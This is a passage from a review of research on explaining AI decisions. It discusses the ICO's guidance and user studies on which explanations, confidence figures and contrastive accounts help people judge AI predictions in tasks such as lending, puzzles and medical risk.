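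The best kind of explanation depends partly on the data, because people can change some facts about themselves and not others. A borrower can spend less next year, so the reasons for a refusal are useful. A patient can't change a genetic result and may prefer to hear what it means and whether the test is reliable. The ICO gives similar advice for urgent decisions. The audience also matters, since people who know the subject can probably follow a rationale, while others may be better off knowing whom to ask.

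For a mortgage, an organisation could follow the ICO's guidance and still give almost any mixture of explanations. The decision has a high impact and uses social data that the borrower can partly change. Together, these factors favour every type of explanation except responsibility, and the ICO wants organisations to explain responsibility even in low-stakes settings. The ICO also admits that there is no firm rule for weighing impact.

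The advice draws on research with the public, including the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. The ICO's remarks about diagnoses resemble what the jurors said about strokes, but because of this link, the resemblance isn't independent support for either. The ICO's *Project explain* (2019), the interim report on that research, acknowledges that the research had limitations.

The guidance has never been binding. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. New regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)* (2026) records. A briefing by the law firm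 Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), says the code will probably start in 2027. The ICO also consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions in spring 2026 and expected to finish it that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the six types and five factors will survive these changes.

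The ICO's five factors do not include the model's confidence. The ICO wants organisations to show the uncertainty of results clearly, for example with error bars, but it doesn't suggest giving a different kind of explanation when the model's confidence is lower. Its advice is also based on what people say they want, which leaves open whether their wishes really differ by sector and whether they make better decisions when they get the explanation they asked for.

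### What people want from an explanation in different uses

The same AI system can have several uses. A loan officer might consult a model to decide on an application, a trainee might study its predictions to learn about lending, and an auditor might check it for discrimination. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether these uses call for different explanations.

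They first surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI. Each expert read about one of five systems, which advised on investments, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. For each of up to six uses of that system, the expert rated from 1 to 5 how important 12 qualities of an explanation were. These included faithfulness (whether the explanation matched how the AI reached its recommendation), stability (whether it stayed consistent for similar cases), translucence (whether it made its own limits clear) and whether it reflected how certain the AI was.

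The second survey went to 32 online workers who owned financial assets and were therefore plausible users of an investment adviser. Most knew little or nothing about explainable AI, so they first learned the 12 terms from examples about film recommendations. They rated five uses. The survey omitted improving the model because few of them had ever built one.

When the researchers combined the two groups, communicating uncertainty came first for decision support, with an average of 4.31. Someone who must act on a prediction needs to know when to distrust it, and one expert wanted to be able to take it with "a grain of salt" when necessary. Completeness, or covering everything the AI takes into account, came tenth. A loan officer, for example, can decide on one application without understanding how the model would treat all the others.

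An auditor needs to understand how the model treats other cases. For auditing, faithfulness scored clearly highest, at 4.66, and completeness rose to third place. For learning about a subject, stability ranked first. A trainee who wants to know what generally makes a borrower reliable gains much more from explanations that don't change arbitrarily between similar cases than from hearing that the model was unsure about one applicant.

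The experts and the investors did not agree equally on all of this, though. Their average ratings for communicating uncertainty were:

| Use | Experts | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with the AI's advice | 4.26 | 4.38 |
| Judging what the AI can do | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| Adjusting how the AI works with one's data | 4.31 | 4.38 |
| Learning about the subject | 3.83 | 4.25 |
| Auditing the AI | 4.00 | 4.12 |

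The low rating for learning came from the experts. The investors' ratings for uncertainty never fell below 4.12, which suggests that they wanted to know about it whatever they were doing. The differences between the two groups' patterns could be due to chance, since the samples were small. Still, these ratings give designers little reason to hide uncertainty from ordinary users in particular settings.

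The two groups also differed on interactivity, meaning whether the explanation can answer follow-up questions. The experts ranked it first for decision support (4.29), while the investors ranked it seventh (3.81). The investors cared more about explanations that suited their own needs and preferences. Liao and colleagues suspect that users would rather get the right explanation immediately than have to question the system for it. These surveys predate ChatGPT, and people now used to asking a chatbot "why?" may feel differently.

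Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A designer would score each kind of explanation on each quality, multiply the scores by the ratings for the intended use and add up the results:

$$\text{suitability for a use} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the explanation's score on quality $i$ and $w_i$ is the importance of that quality for the use. Suppose an explanation by example scores 1 for communicating uncertainty and for being easy to understand, but 0 for stability and completeness, and a set of rules has the opposite scores. For decision support, the combined ratings give the examples 8.38 and the rules 7.22. For auditing, they give the examples 7.66 and the rules 8.25. The order changes, but the differences are small even though the two explanations are as different as the scoring allows. With more realistic scores, the same explanation might rank first for both uses.

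The surveys also cast some doubt on the ICO's emphasis on the domain. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between investments, loans, hiring, diagnosis and criminal justice, but the pattern of ratings did differ between uses. This isn't strong evidence against the ICO, because only about seven experts rated each system and Liao and colleagues deliberately chose five high-stakes decisions. Experts might have answered differently about a film recommender. Still, they seem to have cared more about what the user was trying to do than about the sector. Liao and colleagues also cite some support for the ICO's view on urgency. In earlier research, decision-makers who were short of time had less desire for an explanation of the whole model.

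### What lay users choose for different purposes

In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed people examples of explanations, because people can rate "faithfulness" highly without knowing what a faithful explanation would look like on a screen. In 2019 they interviewed 32 adults with no technical background in AI, for about an hour each. The participants imagined using AI to estimate the price of their house, predict their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or prepare for a biology exam by identifying birds.

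For each task, participants received paper cards showing up to 12 forms of explanation. Eight were explanations in the usual sense, such as highlighted features, similar examples, counterfactual examples and rules. The others gave background, including the model's past performance and the data that went into it. The researchers then named a purpose, such as deciding how far to trust the AI, and participants picked and ranked as many cards as they liked. This produced 248 sets of choices. The share of sets that included each of four cards is shown below, with the number of sets for each purpose in brackets.

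| Purpose | Highlighted features | Counterfactual example | Rule | Past performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how far to trust the AI (38) | 45% | 18% | 42% | 53% |
| Checking for bias (20) | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Improving one's own result (22) | 50% | 82% | 14% | 18% |
| Learning from the AI (14) | 57% | 57% | 86% | 0% |
| Discussing the decision with others (38) | 71% | 29% | 34% | 45% |

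Highlighted features were a safe choice, since participants picked them at least half the time for eight of the 11 purposes. Counterfactuals and rules had narrower uses. Someone who wants a higher price for their house can act on the counterfactual "with another bathroom, the estimate would have been higher", but it does little to show that the estimate is trustworthy. Participants looked at the model's track record to decide whether to trust it. Jin and colleagues think this is because lay users usually can't judge the reasoning for themselves.

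These choices partly support the ICO. People did want performance figures when they needed reassurance, and reasons they could act on when they hoped for a better result. But the ICO's contrast between changeable social data and fixed data about the body works less well, because a diabetes prediction uses some data about the body that can change, such as weight. One participant liked the counterfactual because it told people directly what to do to lower their risk. The explanation people want seems to depend on whether they can change the facts, and the type of data is only a rough guide to that.

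The study can't fully separate the effect of purpose from the effect of task. Participants considered only the purposes that applied to each task, so safety came up only with the self-driving car. If people wanted highlighted features for safety, the reason could have been the purpose or that the features were objects on a road. Some of the percentages also rest on very few choices, such as the 86% for rules in learning, which is 12 sets out of 14.

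More seriously, people sometimes chose explanations they had misread. A "typical example" shows a standard member of a category, such as an average sparrow, whatever the user's own bird looks like. Only seven of the 32 participants clearly understood this, and others thought a typical example was one similar to their own case. Typical examples nevertheless appeared in 94 of the 248 sets. Participants also tended to assume that a highlighted feature caused the outcome and worked independently of other features. A borrower who assumes this about a green bar for "owns a car" might buy a car to improve their chances of getting a loan.

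Participants found similar examples natural, since people often reason by comparison, but they had to infer the model's reasoning themselves and could get it wrong. If the three most similar houses all had large gardens, a participant might conclude that the garden explained the price, even if it had hardly affected the model's estimate.

### Whether added explanations improve answers

Participants in both studies stated preferences, but nobody checked whether they would have made better decisions with the explanations they preferred. Cohen and colleagues did check, using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid with eight panels of shapes and a ninth panel missing, and people chose the missing panel from eight options.

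In the main puzzle experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written rationale, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

The students who worked alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the answer. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the four groups with AI support did not differ significantly from one another. In Cohen and colleagues' smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, an explanation appeared after the answer. When students had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they chose the correct panel 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

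ChatGPT-5's rationales did raise accuracy on the logic questions. The students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each. Cohen and colleagues recorded how often the students followed the AI when it was right and how often they corrected it when it was wrong. To correct it, a student had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
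|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Since the AI was right on six questions in ten, accuracy is 0.6 times the first column plus 0.4 times the second. ChatGPT-5's rationales raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone, with 16 points coming from students accepting more right answers and eight from students correcting more wrong ones. If the rationales had merely been persuasive, students would also have accepted more wrong answers, and the second column would have fallen.

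Students who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 60%. Only the group with ChatGPT-5's rationales did better. The other three groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer, although the students had no way of knowing this. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

In the puzzles, by contrast, written rationales may have led students to correct fewer mistakes. Students who saw them followed 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones, while those who saw probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The rationales seem to have persuaded students to accept answers without checking them, but the difference in corrections narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups received advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, wrote the rationales,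 and DCNet, a neural network built for this kind of puzzle, supplied the probabilities.

Students' ratings would have been a reasonable guide to the best format for each task, but a worse guide to how the other formats ranked. Students rated probabilities highest for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5's rationales highest for the logic questions. On the logic questions, they gave probabilities a slightly higher average trust score than expert rationales (4.00 versus 3.80), but were less accurate with probabilities.

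### Why a verbal argument is easier to check

Suppose a logic question gives the premises that every employee who passed a course got a raise and that Maria got a raise. An AI concludes that Maria passed the course "because only those who passed got a raise". The reader can check the question, see "every" where the AI wrote "only", and reject the answer. The reader can compare the explanation directly with the question because both are written in sentences.

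Suppose the AI explains its answer to a puzzle by writing that "the number of dots rises by one in each row, so the missing panel has four". The reader has to find and count the dots in eight panels and work out whether the pattern holds in every row. The size or shade of the shapes may also follow rules, and the AI may have overlooked one. By the time the reader has checked all this, they have more or less solved the puzzle. Similarly, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a path drawn on a large maze helped people catch errors, but the same route described in words did not.

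The heatmap was visual, so it needed no translation, but it didn't show the model's reasoning. To make it, Cohen and colleagues covered one small patch of the image at a time and measured how much the score of the model's chosen answer changed. The colours show which patches mattered. If the model relied on the right dots but miscounted them, the heatmap would look much the same as for a correct count.

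Cohen and colleagues offer this mismatch between words and pictures as one possible reason for their results. It can't be the whole reason, because the expert rationales were also in words and helped far less than ChatGPT-5's. The experts had written them for a 2021 experiment, so they may have suited these students less well. The AI's ability to explain also differed between the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting shapes, and the researchers sometimes had to tell it how many there were before it could write a rationale. A stronger model, or one that drew its reasoning on the puzzle, might have produced explanations that were easier to check.

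Even so, the results fit poorly with the ICO's five factors. The audience was similar in both tasks, since the participants were university science and engineering students, and each correct answer earned the same payment. Neither task was a decision about a person's life, and the tasks didn't obviously differ in urgency. The five factors would therefore have given a designer little reason to treat logic questions and visual puzzles differently. The ICO's most relevant advice is to give reasons to people who know the subject, because they can follow them, but whether someone can follow an explanation also depends on the task.

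The LSAT result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Every student answered the same ten questions, which the researchers chose so that ChatGPT-5 would get exactly four wrong, so the 60% doesn't estimate how well the model does on the test. With 20 students per group, the 47.5% correction rate comes from 38 corrections out of 80 chances, all on the same four questions. If one or two of ChatGPT-5's rationales for those questions contained an unusually obvious mistake, the rate could be much too high. No group worked alone, so it is also unclear how many of the questions the students could have solved without help.

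The paper also gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for the differences in accuracy and the differences in corrections. These are separate outcomes and an exact match is unlikely, so one figure is probably a copying error. This matters less for accuracy, because in further tests ChatGPT-5's rationales beat each alternative by a wide margin, but it weakens the evidence that they helped students correct mistakes.

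### Leaving the clearest cases to the model

Since no explanation clearly helped with the puzzles, it might be better to change who decides. Cohen and colleagues tested this by calculation. They took the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities and asked what would have happened if the system had sometimes overruled them. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, and $t$ a threshold:

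$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the model's answer} & \text{if } p_1 - p_2 > t \\ \text{the student's answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the system would accept the model's answer if its top two options had probabilities of 70% and 10%. If the probabilities were 35% and 30%, it would leave the decision to the student.

This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Students could not have rejected an answer that the model was sure of, so the share of the model's right answers that became the final answer would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, adding about 11.5 points to overall accuracy. But the model was sometimes sure and wrong, so the share of its wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, which would have taken away about 2.5 points.

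Cohen and colleagues treat the 69.5% as a benchmark, not an experimental result. They devised the rule after the experiment, and nobody has used it. Students who knew that the system would take over the clear cases might try harder on the rest or stop trying. The rule is also unsuitable where the law or good practice requires a person to make the decision, though that person could use the same gap between probabilities to choose which cases to look at more carefully.

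The rule works only if the model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the puzzles, DCNet often spread its probability over several options, which left many decisions to the students. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which the rule would have accepted. If the gap had always exceeded the threshold, the system would have repeated ChatGPT-5's answers and scored 60%, whereas students who read ChatGPT-5's reasons scored 72.5%.

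## How users' own doubts and expectations change the need for an explanation

A loan officer who expects a borrower to repay has little reason to read the model's explanation if the model predicts the same. If the model predicts default, either the officer or the model is wrong, and the explanation might show which. An explanation is worth reading if it could change what the user believes or does, which is more likely when the user is unsure or surprised.

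A rough calculation shows how much a surprising prediction can matter. Suppose the officer is 90% sure of repayment and consults a model that is right 83% of the time, like the one in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. Assume the model is equally accurate for good and bad borrowers and its mistakes are independent of the officer's. By Bayes' rule, a prediction of "repay" multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, and a prediction of "default" divides them by the same number. The officer's odds start at 9 to 1, so they rise to 44 to 1 if the model agrees and fall to 1.8 to 1 if it disagrees. The table gives the chance that the officer's best guess is still wrong after seeing the prediction.

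| Officer's own view | Model predicts "repay" | Model predicts "default" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of repayment | 2% | 35% |
| 55% sure of repayment | 14% | 20% |

An explanation can prevent at most the mistakes the officer would make without it. The confident officer therefore has about 16 times as much to gain from an explanation after a disagreement as after an agreement, while the unsure officer has something to gain either way. Real explanations prevent only some mistakes, and few people calculate odds. But if users behave roughly like this, they should want explanations most when a prediction surprises them.

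### Explanations that address the user's expectation

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023), Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues tested whether an explanation should mention the outcome the user might have expected. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions about the case, so a plain explanation can list the answers that led to it. A contrastive explanation also addresses an outcome the tree did not predict.

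In the first study, some of the 83 participants, who were mostly in Australia, played the director of a childcare centre, with an AI that predicted which children would get a priority place. The others played someone in sales at a telecoms company, with an AI that predicted which customers would leave.

The researchers used the data to work out what a reader might expect. In the childcare data, for example, children with good current childcare were much more likely to go on the waiting list than to get a priority place (54% versus 11%). But the tree predicted a priority place for one such child, because the parents' employment was challenging and the child's health was average. The contrastive explanation gave the two percentages and the reasons this child was different, while the plain explanation gave only the path through the tree.

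Participants saw the facts of each case and the relevant percentages, and guessed the outcome. Then they saw the AI's prediction with both explanations side by side. A mismatch meant that their guess differed from the prediction or that they couldn't decide. Mismatches were not randomly assigned. The published averages imply that participants' guesses matched the prediction about two-thirds of the time in the childcare task and three-quarters of the time in the telecoms task, even though every case contained something that could surprise a reader.

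Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in 112 of the 205 childcare comparisons and the plain one in 45. In the telecoms task, the figures were 117 and 78 out of 252, and the preference was clear only when the prediction had differed from the participant's guess. The ratings, from 1 to 5, show how the mismatch mattered:

| Rating | Guess matched: contrastive | Guess matched: plain | Guess differed: contrastive | Guess differed: plain |
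|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare: understanding the AI's reasoning | 3.61 | 3.20 | 3.61 | 2.66 |
| Childcare: willingness to act on the prediction | 3.64 | 3.41 | 3.40 | 2.87 |
| Telecoms: willingness to act on the prediction | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.25 | 2.83 |

The advantage of the contrastive explanation grew mostly because surprised people rated the plain explanation lower. They didn't rate the contrastive explanation much higher than other people did, and in the childcare task they were less willing to act on it. Maruf and colleagues tested the matched and mismatched cases separately, which is weaker evidence of a shift than directly testing whether the advantage grew.

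The contrastive explanations were about twice as long, at 60 words on average, and people may have preferred them for the extra detail. But length can't fully explain the preference. Some contrastive explanations covered cases where the outcome was as expected but a factor that should have mattered had no effect. In the telecoms task, participants chose the plain explanation over these by 20 to 14. They seem to have cared more about a surprising outcome than about a surprising reason for an expected one.

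An AI system usually doesn't know what its user expects, and Maruf and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are a safe default because they help or, at worst, do no harm. This slightly overstates their safety, because childcare participants who had guessed correctly found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the contrastive explanations than in the plain ones. The study also measured whether people were willing to act, not whether they should have acted. A persuasive explanation against the user's expectation would be harmful if the expectation was right and the decision tree was wrong.

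The second study suggests that people are curious about other outcomes even when nothing has surprised them. Eighty-nine people, nearly all in North America, imagined being patients whose risk of heart disease an AI had classified as high or low. They read a plain explanation and received the goal of understanding, changing or keeping the prediction. Then they chose at least three of six follow-up questions. "Which factor changes will result in a specific different prediction for me?" ranked first for understanding and changing the prediction, and second for keeping it. Participants had failed to guess the prediction in only 13% of cases, too few to examine the effect of surprise. Each goal also came with a different patient, which could explain some of the differences between goals.

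### When the system seems to be wrong

Experiments by Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill give less support to the idea that surprised users want a contrast. In the first, published in 2021, they hypothesized that factual explanations, which give the reasons for the actual output, would suit correct predictions. For incorrect predictions, a counterfactual explanation that mentioned the output the user expected would be better. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) summarizes the results as supporting the first hypothesis but not the second.

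In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) gave participants scenarios about a program that sorts texts into categories and asked what explanations they would want. One group chose from a list that included factual, counterfactual and mixed explanations, as well as no explanation. Another group, of 55 people, answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people didn't need an explanation, and those who did usually wanted a factual one. When it didn't match, no type was a clear favourite, although people asked for mechanistic explanations, which describe how the system works, more often than any other kind.

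The two sets of results may differ because a surprise can mean either that the reader missed something or that the program made a mistake. In the childcare example, the tree had used a combination of facts that the reader could easily have overlooked, and the explanation pointed it out. But if a program files a football report under "politics", a reader who can see that this is wrong won't be satisfied by hearing what would have made it "sport", and may reasonably wonder how the program works. The choices offered to participants also differed. Maruf and colleagues' contrastive explanations contained all the information in the plain ones, so their participants could get the contrast without giving up the reasons.

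*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, which covered targeted advertising as well as loans, found that counterfactuals may not be popular in general, either. Riveiro speculates that people first want to learn how a system works, and that counterfactuals become more useful to them once they know the basics.

A system that adapted its explanations to users' surprise would need to estimate what they expected. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project in which Riveiro's team is trying to model these expectations and plans to test the results with clinicians and teachers.

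### How strongly surprise predicts the wish for an explanation

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured surprise directly. These robots choose their actions using stored beliefs, goals and plans, so they can report the belief or plan behind an action. Thirty-three students and academics looked at a picture of a kitchen robot and read up to six descriptions of it doing something unexpected. In one, the robot was asked to put used cups in the dishwasher, but it went to the dishwasher first and left the cups on the table. For each description, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

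Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. For a surprise rating of $s$, the fitted model is

$$\text{odds of wanting an explanation} = 0.22 \times 3.30^{s}$$

Under the model, about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 71% at the second point on the surprise scale and 89% at the third. So an odds ratio of 3.3 doesn't mean people are three times as likely to want an explanation, since most already want one after a mild surprise.

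The 120 answers came from only 33 people, who may have differed in how readily they say yes, but the analysis seems to treat each answer as independent. Every scenario also described an action that the researchers considered unexpected. The study therefore shows that people are more likely to want an explanation of an unexpected action when it surprises them more, but not how often they want explanations of routine actions.

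Participants gave an average usefulness rating of 4.38 out of 5 to explanations that named the key circumstance, such as the dishwasher door being closed. Explanations that named only the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5. Longer lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and lists of its intentions scored 3.34, so people wanted the fact that made sense of the surprise more than a full account.

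Wang and colleagues used these results to build a simple rule for when a robot should explain an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so the same sequence doesn't prompt a second explanation. They implemented the rule in software but didn't test it with users.

A similar rule for loans would be easy to write if officers recorded their own decision before seeing the model's. The system could then show an explanation only when the two decisions differed. But an officer who was unsure and agreed with the model would get no explanation, despite still having a 14% chance of being wrong in the earlier calculation.

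### Why asking people inflates the need

Participants in the robot study could say yes to an explanation without giving anything up. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a "why-not mentality" that earlier researchers had noticed, in which people tend to accept an explanation they are offered, whether or not they need it, because they don't consider the time it will take to read or the clutter it will add to the screen. Open questions avoid this problem but create another, because people have to imagine what they might have wanted. The why-not mentality probably inflates the 42% figure for unsurprised people, though it doesn't easily explain why demand rose with surprise.

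Deters and colleagues looked for signs that a user needs an explanation, which software could detect without asking. In late 2024, they asked 66 people to recall moments of confusion with any software they had recently used, not just AI, and to describe what they did and how they felt. From the answers, the researchers compiled 17 signs in users' behaviour, eight system events (such as an error or a long loading time), and 14 emotions or physical reactions. The most common behaviour was going back and forth between parts of the program, which came up 44 times.

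Signs in users' behaviour seem better for detecting confusion about a menu than doubt about a prediction. Participants reported 99 needs that concerned how to use the software, and they usually described behaviour that a program could have detected. They described such behaviour for only four of the 15 needs that concerned knowledge of the subject. For example, a loan officer who wonders whether two missed payments matter may just sit and think, which would give a program little to detect.

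The catalogue also started from cases in which people remembered needing an explanation, so it can't show how often people behave the same way without needing one. An officer who flicks between two screens, for example, might be lost or might be comparing two applicants. Deters and colleagues present the signs as preliminary and have not tested them yet.

In an earlier study, Deters and other colleagues made explanations available throughout a program and counted which ones people opened. Because opening an explanation takes effort, people have a reason to decline. Counting opens would still miss people who need an explanation but avoid it, as Chan's loan officers did when their bonus depended on repayment.

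### What unsure users do with an explanation

A user's doubts can affect how much advice they follow without affecting how they use the explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that advised people on shift plans. People who were less confident in their decisions accepted more of the advice, with or without explanations. Explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they felt, and there was no reliable sign that the explanations mattered more to unsure users.

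Accepting more advice when unsure can be sensible. In the earlier calculation, the officer who was 55% sure of repayment should switch after a prediction of default, while the officer who was 90% sure should not. Worryingly, though, eye tracking showed that when an explanation was present, participants spent more time looking at it and less time on the shift plan, which they needed to check the advice. Four of them linked explanations with being more willing to act on the advice. The researchers concluded that participants had used the explanation as reassurance, not as evidence to evaluate.

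### Why people may avoid explanations of risk or doubt

The calculation at the start of this section covers only whether an explanation would improve a decision. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* adds the emotional and cognitive value of knowing, following a 2020 theory of information-seeking by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein. Any of these three values can be negative, which gives people a reason to avoid the information. People also have to estimate the values before reading an explanation, and the paper argues that familiar biases distort their estimates.

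Some biases would make people ask for too much explanation. For example, a user might keep asking why a forecast is bad because they believe that understanding it will help them change an outcome they can't control. Other biases would make people ask for too little. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may think they know how it works and stop reading its reasons. Someone planning their finances may skip a passage headed "limitations" because it would make them anxious. Such avoidance matters most for explanations of uncertainty, because the people with the most reason to read them might be the most reluctant to.

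The position paper presents no new data, but other experiments are relevant to parts of its account. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that people value an explanation's practical use. The robot study is consistent with the idea that people seek explanations to repair their understanding, although a surprised person might also want one for practical reasons. Chan found the clearest evidence of avoidance, but it concerned discrimination rather than doubt. An officer who learns that the model has seen few similar borrowers faces a different discomfort, and might even welcome the excuse to decide alone. To test the claim about doubt, researchers would have to offer people an explanation of the model's uncertainty and record who declined to open it.

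## Telling users how sure the model is, and why

A system can give its user a confidence figure, an explanation of its answer or an explanation of its uncertainty. The two explanations are easy to confuse because both consist of reasons, but the reasons can point in opposite directions. One claim in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment was that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The language model Qwen2.5-14B read two documents and called the claim false. Each participant saw one of three messages:

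| Message | For the windmill claim |
|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | The AI judges the claim false, with 31% certainty |
| Explanation of the answer | The claim rests on a distorted quotation. According to the full quotation, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. The other document also contradicts the claim |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | A headline contradicts the claim, which raises certainty that it is false. But the headline repeats the claim's words "never generate", and another phrase about the energy spent on building also matches the claim, which lowers certainty |

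The two explanation groups also saw the 31%. The explanation of the answer includes good reasons for "false" but doesn't show that the model was unsure. The explanation of the uncertainty suggests a cause: the headline repeats the claim to deny it, and the model seems to have counted the repeated words as support. A reader who notices this can dismiss the model's uncertainty and be more confident in the answer than the model was. The 31% alone would have made the same reader more cautious.

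An explanation of a model's uncertainty could therefore help people judge whether that uncertainty is reasonable. Whether it does depends on how people respond to the confidence figure itself, and on whether software can identify why the model is uncertain.

### What a confidence figure adds to an explanation

In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) tested the effect of adding a confidence figure to an explanation of the model's answer. Their 86 participants imagined living in a retirement village that used an AI to predict coronary heart disease. In each of four cases, they guessed the outcome and then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. For example, one resident was at risk because of her age and high triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood), despite her optimal blood pressure. Participants rated from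 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction, then rated it again after seeing a statement about the AI's uncertainty.

The statement came in two formats. A confidence statement read "the AI is 90% confident". A frequency statement added that, among 200 residents like this one, the AI had been right about 180. The confidence was either 90% or 65%, and the number of similar residents was either 200 or 20. One group saw only confidence statements, another only frequency statements, and a third a confidence statement followed by a frequency statement. The table shows how much acceptance ratings changed from those given after the explanation alone.

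| | 90% confident | 65% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence statement only | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| Frequency statement only | +0.57 | −0.38 |
| Both: after the confidence statement | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Both: after the frequency statement | +0.64 | −0.33 |

Showing a confidence figure of 90% raised acceptance and showing 65% lowered it, whatever the format. This suggests that people who saw no figure had assumed the AI's confidence was somewhere in between. If acceptance rises in a straight line from 65% to 90%, the figure that would have left it unchanged is about 73% for the groups that saw one format and 77% for the group that saw both. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two points, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. Leaving out the confidence figure therefore affects acceptance, because people will probably accept a 65% prediction more readily when they don't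 know how confident the AI is.

Acceptance depended more on whether the AI agreed with participants' own guesses than on the confidence figure. In the groups that saw one format, the average acceptance rating before any figure appeared was 5.85 when the AI agreed with the participant and 4.00 when it did not. Ratings differed by only about 0.75 points between confidence figures of 90% and 65%. In the group that saw both formats, the statements slightly reduced acceptance of predictions that matched people's guesses and increased acceptance of those that did not.

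People who saw both formats strongly preferred frequencies. They chose the frequency statement 90 times out of 116 when asked which would help them make a better decision, and the confidence statement ten times. The comparison was slightly unfair, since the frequency statement contained the confidence statement and more. But the extra information is useful, because a record of 18 right out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%, while 180 out of 200 narrows the range to about 85% to 93%. Participants who saw only frequencies seem to have noticed this difference, because their acceptance rose by 0.43 points on average when there were 200 similar residents and fell by 0.23 when there were 20. The group that had already seen the percentage showed no clear effect of this kind.

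Zukerman and Maruf chose the confidence percentages themselves instead of taking them from the model. The study therefore shows that people respond to a confidence figure, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

### How the user's own confidence changes the effect

Papantonis and Belle (2023) did measure decisions in *Why not both?*, where they asked 112 Americans to predict whether people in census data earned more than $100,000 a year (after an adjustment for inflation). In each of 16 cases, participants made a prediction, rated their confidence in it, saw the model's advice and gave a final answer. The cases were chosen so that the four combinations of a sure or unsure person with a sure or unsure model came up equally often. The model counted as sure if it gave a probability of at least 80% and as unsure if it gave 65% or less. It was right in 75% of the cases, about as often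 as the participants were without help.

Four groups received increasing amounts of information. The first saw only the model's prediction, and the second also saw its confidence in that prediction. The third was also told how often each of the two possible predictions turned out to be right. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each feature mattered, in that case and in general.

The advice helped most when the person was unsure and the model was sure. In those cases, accuracy rose significantly in every group except the third. When the person was sure and the model was not, accuracy hardly changed. When both were sure, it fell slightly, and the fall was significant only in the group with explanations. Papantonis and Belle suggest that explanations and high confidence together may have led people to rely on the model a little too much.

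The feature charts did not improve accuracy beyond what the confidence figure achieved, but people who saw them reported understanding the model better and scored higher on a nine-question test of their understanding. Part of this difference may come from screening. People who saw the charts were included only if they correctly answered at least two of three questions about them, while the other groups were not screened this way. Those who were excluded might also have done worse on the final questions.

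Participants also rated how far they had relied on the model in each case. Their ratings were 7.8% lower when they were sure of their own answer and only 2.4% higher when the model was sure of its answer. In the group that saw only the prediction and the confidence figure, ratings were 9.8% higher when the model was sure. In the groups that saw more, the model's confidence made almost no difference. Any additional information, not only explanations, may have weakened the effect, since it had already disappeared in the third group, which saw no explanations.

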